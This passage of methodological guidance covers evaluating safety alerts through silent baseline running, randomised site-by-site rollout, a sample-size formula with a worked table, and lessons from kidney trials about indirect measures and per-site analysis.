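Recording should begin before the alert is introduced. As in SCREEN, the software can run silently for a few weeks and log when it would have given an alert, while people work as usual. Without this baseline, an organisation can't tell whether people are responding to the alert or doing what they would have done anyway. If the organisation then introduces the alert at one site after another, in random order, it can also separate the alert's effect from changes that affect every site, such as bad weather or new staff. Silent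 running suits a new alert, since switching off one that people already rely on could be dangerous.

Small organisations will learn more from appropriateness than from outcomes, because bad outcomes are rare. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two alert designs at the usual level of significance, each design needs about

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

alerts, where *p₁* and *p₂* are the rates under the two designs. Suppose a new design halves crashes from 2% of alerts to 1%, and raises correct choices from 70% to 85%.

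| What the organisation compares | Alerts needed for each design | Time needed at 200 alerts a year |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes | about 2,300 | 23 years |
| Correct choices | about 118 | 14 months |

Counting correct choices is only an indirect way to measure whether outcomes improve. In the kidney trials, staff did more of what the experts recommended, but patients did no better. An organisation should therefore examine every bad outcome that follows a "correct" choice, because its list of acceptable responses may be wrong.

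An evaluation should also look at the results separately for each site, shift or team. In the first kidney trial, the overall death rate was 8.9% both with and without the alert, and a possible problem was visible only in the figures for individual hospitals.
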